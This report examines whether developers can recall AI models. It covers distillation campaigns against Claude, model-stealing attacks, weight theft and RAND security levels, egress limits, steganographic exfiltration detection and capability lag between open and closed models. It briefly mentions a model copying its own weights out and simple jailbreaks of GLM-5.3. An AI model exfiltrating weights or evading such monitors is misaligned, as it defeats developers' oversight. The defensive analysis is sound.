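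Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The post summarises this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

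OpenAI and Google have also reported attacks on their models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. The Decoder adds that the attackers mostly want the models' reasoning, which is difficult and expensive to train from scratch.

The American government has taken up the accusation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo promising to share intelligence with American developers, help them develop joint countermeasures and explore action against those responsible. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's list, said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the core of these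 companies' strategy.

China has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware reported. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves accused of training on pirated books and scraped articles, and Thinking Machines, also an American developer, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

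In their warning, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. At most, GPT-5 could have contributed to later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems don't disprove the general charge, but they are reasons for caution about the details.

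The claim that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's strategy is also hard to reconcile with *DeepSeek-R1*. An early version of R1 improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on competition mathematics through reinforcement learning with automatic checks of its answers. DeepSeek also applied the method to a model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have absorbed that model's reasoning from the web. The older model scored 22.3 percent after this training, against 7.9 percent for its standard version. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is right, distillation could have saved the company time without being the only way to build a reasoning model.

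### What 16 million exchanges would cost

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were or how much was paid for them, so any estimate of the cost rests on assumptions. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and the price was $20 per million output tokens, the whole collection would contain 32 billion tokens and cost about $640,000, or $27 per account. If the answers were as long as DeepSeek's own training examples, the cost would be about $1.7 million. These estimates exclude prompt charges, any reseller fees and the cost of training the student model.

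The table divides the exchanges by developer, using the same assumptions of 2,000 tokens and $20.

| Developer | Exchanges, at least | Main targets | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | $6,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | $136,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | $520,000 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Its alleged total is less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train other models on R1's outputs. The number of exchanges may understate their value, though, because DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a good grader can improve a model without supplying text to imitate. Anthropic's figures also cover only Claude, whereas the agencies' warning covers several American developers'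 models.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. On these assumptions, adding the price of Claude's answers would hardly change that figure. The criticism makes more sense if "true cost" includes what American companies spent building the teacher models.

Even a quick recall would probably give little protection against copying. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days before its withdrawal in June. In that time, 24,000 accounts sending about 11 requests a day each could have collected as many answers as DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Moonshot might have collected the data in June or after Fable 5 returned in July. Either way, if the agencies are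 right, Kimi K3 now has some of Fable 5's abilities, and nobody can recall it because its weights are public.

### Defences and their cost to honest customers

A developer can hide the model's reasoning and show customers only a summary or the final answer. *The Distillation Game* found that models trained on summaries learned less than those trained on full reasoning, but still benefited. Training on answers alone generally helped even less. Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers, because a programmer can't see where the model went wrong and a doctor can't check why it recommended a drug.

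Account checks can keep out some people who want to copy a model. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which it says were the most common routes to fraudulent accounts. Genuine students and small companies therefore face the most extra paperwork. Better checks would also help with restrictions like the one in June, when Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

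Limits on requests make copying harder but also slow down heavy legitimate users. A limit on each account would do little against the campaigns Anthropic described. If an account spread its 670 exchanges over a month, it would send about 22 a day, fewer than many programmers do. Developers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, which requires help from cloud partners. On Bedrock, for example, Anthropic has to rely on AWS to notice copying. The September warning recommends that developers, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see.

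The same warning recommends subtly altering answers to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), developers can also switch these customers to a weaker model without telling them. This could make stolen answers less useful, but honest customers flagged by mistake would be unable to tell, as with the hidden limits that Anthropic originally built into Fable 5.

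Secretly weakening the answers given to suspected copiers could affect many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90 percent of the copiers but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 21,600 copiers and 49,880 honest customers, so about 70 percent of the accounts receiving worse answers would belong to honest customers. The false-alarm rate would have to be much lower for the practice to be fair to them.

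A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a developer puts into its model's text, for instance by slightly favouring certain words. A student model trained on enough of this text may reproduce the pattern, which would be evidence of copying. But restricting the choice of words can make the text slightly worse for everyone.

Developers may be able to identify a student's teacher without a watermark. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that compares a suspected student with a similar model that never trained on the teacher's answers. In one experiment, the test correctly identified each of three possible teachers after the student had trained on only 32 examples. But these were controlled tests, and this student had just 1.5 billion weights. A commercial model trained on text from many teachers would probably be much harder to trace.

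A developer's contract may forbid customers to train rival models on its model's outputs, and proof of copying would help the developer enforce that ban. The developer could close the customer's account and sue, but people who later download the imitation model never agreed to the contract. Suing a company in another country may achieve little if the courts there are unsympathetic. Broad bans on training can also deter academics, who sometimes build imitation models for research.

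These defences are mostly useful before a copy exists. A developer that finds a copy may win damages or get its government to pressure the copier, but it can't switch the copy off.

### Recovering part of the model itself

Distillation reproduces a model's behaviour in different weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an ordinary API could also leak some of the original weights. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity in how to express its numbers.

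The final layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores therefore follow a pattern, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out the list's length and reconstruct the layer. Carlini and colleagues also found the list's length for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its full final layer would cost less than $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission to extract the layers and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

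One layer can't answer a question by itself. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that nobody has extended the last-layer attack to deeper layers because of how the model's outputs depend on them, not because researchers have overlooked a method. An outsider who wants a working copy of the original model still has to obtain the weights file.

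## Theft and leaks of weights

A single theft of a hosted model's weights permanently ends the developer's power to recall that model, just as publishing the weights would. The developer may not notice the theft, because its own copy is still there. The thief can also pass the weights on, and after that nobody knows how many copies exist or where they are.

### How a stolen model differs from a distilled one

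Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model with all its abilities, whereas a rival that distils the model has to collect many of its answers and train on them, and usually ends up with a weaker model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), lists only two other things a thief needs: the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights, and computing power, which at the time cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Training GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million.

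The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Filters and classifiers remain on the developer's servers. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with them, but the thief can alter the weights to remove those refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how people already do this to models they have downloaded. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless", and the same would be true of a stolen model.

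Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5's hacking abilities with no classifiers to bypass.

American officials have blurred the difference between theft and distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and science adviser Michael Kratsios both described distillation as "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. RAND also counts distillation as one way to attack a model. But a developer that catches a distiller can close the accounts and stop the copying partway, and it can also cut off anyone who uses a hosted model with a stolen password. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw in OpenAI's service that let researchers move a model's private reasoning from one model to another. That could make distillation cheaper, but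 no weights left OpenAI, and a host can repair such a flaw on its own servers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. The methods include guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies.

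It then sorted attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort (OC2) | Individual hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
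| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | A major power that badly wants one particular model |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy on its network. RAND does not expect SL2 to stop employees from taking the weights, and it calls employees one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, only a few people are allowed to work with the weights, and they do so through software that makes copying difficult. The company also needs two independent layers of security, because it has to assume that an attacker will get through one. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data.

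The estimates for the upper levels are the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed about what ordinary criminals can do, but they differed widely about spies, bribery and physical intrusion. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, because advanced attackers usually stay hidden for years and the public hears about only some of their operations. It also warned that the difficulty of an attack could change, which has probably happened since 2024 as AI models have become much better at hacking.

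### What developers claim and what outsiders found

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people have to approve any access to the weights, and only approved programs can run on staff computers. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* describes both statements.

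Outsiders have made similar assessments. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report relied on two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic's admission also makes the report more credible, at least for Anthropic.

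OpenAI has promised foreign governments that there will be no unapproved access. If the rating is right, it can probably keep that promise against most criminals, but not against a determined state. The assessments cover only two companies, so they don't show how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would score. Anthropic's remark about the whole industry is a competitor's opinion, though Anthropic counts itself among the companies falling short.

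Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to improve both the protection of its weights and the model's behaviour, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). It now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on tightly restricted groups of machines, and it is replacing outside software with its own where it can. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

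Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing also mentions a delay of more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. This may be the same delay. A company can be sued over false statements in such a filing, so it is better evidence than a blog post that Anthropic takes theft seriously, though it does not show that the new measures work.

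Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. Cutting systems off is especially hard for a developer that hosts its model. Hosting lets the developer recall the model, but customers can use it only if the weights stay on machines that constantly exchange data with the public.

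### Past leaks and recent break-ins

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, whose weights appeared online for anyone to download in March 2023, after Meta had given them to selected researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that one of the company's models had also leaked, through a customer with early access.

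In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, who were the source of the leak. This is strong evidence against sharing weights even with a few trusted parties, but it is little evidence of how well a developer can guard a model that never leaves its own servers.

No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that no thefts occurred, since a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and a company might not announce a theft it discovered.

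Security testers have got far into both leading companies, though. In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in under 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They started with a malicious image on a public developer forum, reached OpenAI's private code and spent less than $3,000 on AI. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) names Claude as one of their tools.

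In October a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic in under 12 hours through flaws in the outside software that Anthropic uses for sales and personnel. It reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about the company's most advanced models. Anthropic says that it cut off the access the same day and that Cathedral did not reach the weights, the code or customers' conversations. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger. Cathedral sells security services and profits from alarming reports. But Alex Stamos, a security chief at another company who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought they were serious and that Anthropic could have done much better.

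Infobae concludes that each company has weak security for its ordinary office systems and strong security for its models, and that the strong security stopped the testers. But its account doesn't show that they tried to reach the models. The internal messages they did reach would help someone who wanted to try, because such messages can reveal who works with the weights and which systems those people use. A thief could then trick or bribe them.

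Hacktron's members described themselves as three guys with AI subscriptions. If a team that small can reach a leading developer's code in three days, a company may need stronger defences to stop criminal groups today than when RAND wrote its list.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A frontier model's weights are far larger than the text that customers receive, so a developer can slow theft of the weights while still serving customers by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. This cap is called an egress limit, and Anthropic had a preliminary version in place in May 2025.

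The time needed to move a model over a network is

$$t = \frac{8Nb}{R}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ is the number of bytes per weight, $R$ is the speed in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares it with two smaller models, also at one byte per weight.

| Model | 1 gigabit a second | 100 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second |
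|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| 405 billion weights | 54 minutes | 9 hours | 37.5 days |
| 1 trillion weights | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |

At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy the largest model over a weekend, but at 1 megabit a second the thief would have to stay unnoticed for three months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls limiting transfer speeds one of the most straightforward defences, but warns that compression makes theft easier.

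The cap slows the transfer, which gives the developer's monitoring more time to detect it. If the monitoring had a 5 percent chance of noticing the leak on any given day, a 22-hour transfer would succeed 95 percent of the time and a 93-day transfer less than 1 percent of the time. If the daily chance were only 1 percent, the 93-day transfer would succeed 39 percent of the time, so a developer with poor monitoring gains much less from the cap. These figures also assume that each day brings an independent chance of detection. If the thief has found a blind spot in the monitoring, a longer transfer may be no more likely to be detected.

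Early detection also limits the loss. If the developer cut off the 93-day transfer after 30 days, the thief would have about a third of the file, which is not a working model.

At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries some 31,000 tokens a second, enough to write about 600 answers at once at 50 tokens a second each. A service with hundreds of millions of users needs many times that, so the developer would have to cap each group of machines separately. A thief who controlled 100 groups could take a different part of the file from each, for a combined 100 megabits a second, and the theft would again take 22 hours. The developer therefore has to watch the total as well as each group. A thief who used the whole cap would crowd out customers, who would complain. Using only a tenth of the cap would lengthen the theft from 93 days to about two and a half years.

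A thief could also try to hide data inside ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that the developer require every outgoing message to match an incoming request, and check whether the model would really have produced the answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that a developer can apply after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The test quickly caught cruder attempts on all four models in the study, but after 250 answers it had still not caught some attempts that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

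With the checks limiting a thief to 0.03 bits per token, stealing the trillion-weight model would take about 267 trillion tokens, or more than eight years of output from a service that writes a million tokens a second. But a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a customer's disk, would need only the key, which typically has 256 bits and would fit into about 8,500 tokens.

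Egress limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte. RAND's higher security levels therefore include searches for unauthorised devices and, at SL4, a ban on bringing devices near the stored weights. An administrator with permission to raise an egress limit could defeat it too, so RAND wants the hardware to enforce it. The same limits would slow down a model that tried to copy its own weights out.

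### More sites, more people to trust

Every site that hosts a model needs a usable copy of the weights, machines to run it and people to maintain them. RAND advises companies to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, and it lists extra, less secure copies among 38 ways attackers could steal weights. Commercial hosting encourages companies to keep copies at more sites, because customers want servers nearby and spare capacity when one site fails.

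Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance per year that its copy will be stolen or leaked, independently of the others. The developer's annual risk of at least one theft or leak is 1 percent with one site, 4.9 percent with five, and 18 percent with 20. If each of the 20 sites has ten administrators, a thief can choose among 200 people to bribe or blackmail. The sites' risks are not fully independent, since a flaw in software they all use could expose them all at once. Some sites are also less secure than others, and a thief would look for the weakest.

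When a partner runs the site, the developer must also trust the partner's hiring, suppliers and monitoring. On Bedrock, for instance, Anthropic relies on AWS to notice a theft. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) requires a company's suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. Protected hardware can keep a partner's administrators from reading the weights, but somebody has to check that every site has set it up correctly.

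## Training methods that spread without the weights

Other companies can train models that match a hosted one without stealing its weights or training on its answers. Recalling a model therefore doesn't remove a capability, such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw, from other companies' models. By Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7 could still produce the disputed exploit after Fable 5 was withdrawn. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o removed only one flattering model, and any company that trains on users' thumbs-up ratings may produce another.

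A recall can keep a capability out of other hands only until models outside the developer's control match the hosted one. The *capability lag* is the time from the hosted model's release until that happens. If the lag is four months and the developer withdraws the model three months after release, the recall can keep the capability out of other hands for about one more month.

### How a method gets out

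The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, but a researcher can explain the idea behind its training in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data do not prevent.

Training methods can spread through published papers. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it. Released code saves other developers from writing and debugging their own. Staff also take what they know to other companies, as when a group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic. Even without taking any files, a departing researcher can remember which experiments failed, which may save the new employer months.

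A product can help rivals even if its developer explains nothing, because they learn that a solution exists. A research director who knows this can justify a longer search, whereas funding an approach that nobody has shown to work is a gamble.

Rivals may also find the method independently, since they read the same papers and use similar machines. Distillation also helps them catch up, because it gives them some of the leading model's answers as well as the idea.

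### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI disclosed that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it used. OpenAI withheld the details of the training and, partly for competitive advantage, hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

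DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its method on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. At the core of the method is a simple scoring rule. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's score is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are right, a right answer scores only +0.58, so the model learns more from an occasional success on a hard problem than from another success on an easy one.

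A programmer can write this rule in a few lines of code, but it is harder to find a strong starting model, collect many problems that a program can grade, and keep a long training run stable. DeepSeek did not release its full training code, so Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to rebuild the missing parts.

DeepSeek published the scoring rule in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared. Moonshot described its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1, so at least two companies had reached similar methods at about the same time. The dates don't show how much of this came from OpenAI's example, from distillation or from work the companies would have done anyway. But once R1 was out, others would still have had reasoning models even if OpenAI had withdrawn o1.

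GPT-4 took much longer to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, the largest Llama 3, reached GPT-4's level. OpenAI had withheld the method in both cases, but GPT-4 probably took longer partly because matching it meant paying for an enormous training run, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had.

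### Measuring the lag

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. They used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

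To decide whether one model was significantly better than another, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model beat an older leader in at least 5 percent of the samples, they counted it as having plausibly caught up. This test is generous, and when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

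Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the difference between the two tests, so it is weak evidence that the lag is growing. Edwards and Emberson also think their method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

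In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

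For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The lag in hacking therefore seems to have shrunk, while the general lag measured by Epoch grew slightly. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. It also says it did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the actual lag may be somewhat shorter.

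### Why estimates for one model differ

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It borrowed its method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted both sets of numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and compared the abilities with the models' release dates.

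| Who tested DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI, on short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, on the simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI, across five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

DeepSeek had an interest in choosing flattering tests, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead. But CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public. The gap between the models depends heavily on the benchmark. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three sets of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 96 to 100, but 44 percent on CAISI's private test of translating code between programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.

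A model's lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score on a general index to the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. R1 was 130 days behind at release, exactly the time since o1-preview came out.

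Even if Anthropic had made its recall of Fable 5 permanent, anyone could have downloaded a model with a higher overall score within five months of Fable 5's launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score in November. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which matched that score 175 days after Fable 5 had reached it.

But a general index gives little information about the hacking ability that worried the American government. AISI had cautioned that its July results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. Kimi K3, released in July, did not repeat it. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to exploit flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best closed models became able to run arbitrary code in 20 of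 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Two months later Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic gave that model to a limited group of defenders. The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts.

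An independent estimate is less alarming than that of Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier, which probably means February or March, shortly before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore do the same kinds of things as Mythos Preview, but less well.

### The falling cost of catching up

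Followers also benefit because training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Chips improve, and so does *algorithmic efficiency*, as better methods need less computation to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months.

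Epoch has since estimated the gain at a factor of about 6 a year. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year for matching a capability that some model already has.

If a training run costs $C_0$ today and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the cost of matching it after $t$ years is

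$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

For a $100 million run, ignoring cheaper chips, the estimates give these results:

| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Time until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | $17 million | 15 months |
| 16 times | $6 million | 10 months |
| 60 times | $2 million | 7 months |

These estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues tried to isolate improvements in general methods. Estimates of what it takes to catch up compare the leader's spending with a thrifty follower's, so they can also include what the follower saved by knowing what works and by training on answers from the leader's model. The leader may also have spent more than it needed to because it wanted to be first.

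In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score 21 months later with about a sixth of the estimated computation, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.8 times a year. In the same data, the May 2025 version of R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet only three months later with about an eighth of the computation. Training methods surely did not become eight times better in three months, so most of the second reduction must have come from something else.

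The cost of one run also leaves out salaries and failed experiments. DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million, for example, covered only the final training of V3. Projecting the highest rate very far is unreliable, since it implies $28,000 would be enough after two years.

### Leaders get more for their money too

Cheaper training does not necessarily let followers overtake the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. Under the *access effect*, more people can afford to train a model of a given standard. Under the *performance effect*, everyone, including the leader, can train a better model with the same resources.

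Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million. If efficiency triples in a year, the follower can build what would have cost $300 million a year earlier, and the leader can build what would have cost $3 billion. The follower now has more dangerous abilities than before but is still behind the leader.

Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the developers who spend the most will usually discover new dangerous capabilities first. They want those developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find, and governments to prepare defences for when many others have the same capabilities. On this view, a recall is most useful soon after launch, while no other developer has the capability.

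One objection is that a lead may not help against some dangers. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a better model in a friendly laboratory doesn't stop the amateur. The harm depends on how many people can use the first model and whether defences exist.

The leader can also have little room left to improve. V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 on mathematics problems that both could nearly always solve, so the leader's extra resources gave it very little advantage there. Both effects depend on better methods reaching everyone. If the leader kept its improvements secret, its own performance would improve while followers waited longer for access.

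### What could slow the spread

The evidence that secrecy slows the spread of training methods is mixed. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but DeepSeek still matched o1-preview in 130 days. DeepSeek might have done it sooner if it had known the method, but there is no way to test this.

Hiding a model's reasoning may help more. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with American developers' hidden reasoning and tighter defences against distillation. It suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, up from three to six. This forecast is secondhand and also reflects a chip shortage, so it does not show the effect of secrecy alone.

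Developers can also keep a whole model private. Rivals then can't distil it, and if the developer says nothing about it, they don't learn that such a model is possible. This secrecy may already be having some effect that published lags miss, because those lags are measured from the day a closed model becomes public. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

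Governments can limit computing power instead. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent processors to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases for lack of advanced chips and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Those reports suggest the rules have had some effect. However, DeepSeek is trying to avoid the rules by moving to Huawei's chips, and greater efficiency lets every company do more with the chips it has.

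Efficiency gains also weaken agreed limits on training. Suppose governments ban training runs above $10^{26}$ operations because a dangerous capability currently needs that many. After a year, it would need about $3 \times 10^{25}$ if efficiency tripled, or less than $2 \times 10^{24}$ at MIRI's highest rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they would have to monitor more developers, including smaller ones.

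Developers could instead agree to leave dangerous material out of their training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons in some studies, though one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The agreement would also have to include every developer able to train such a model, since a company outside it could publish an unfiltered model that nobody could recall.

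## Whether a power to recall gives a second chance after a failure

A recall can't undo harm that a model has already done, but it may give the developer a second attempt. OpenAI got one in 2025, when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, worked out what had probably gone wrong and added tests for the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that nobody will get a second attempt with AI that can overpower humanity.

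### The argument for one critical try

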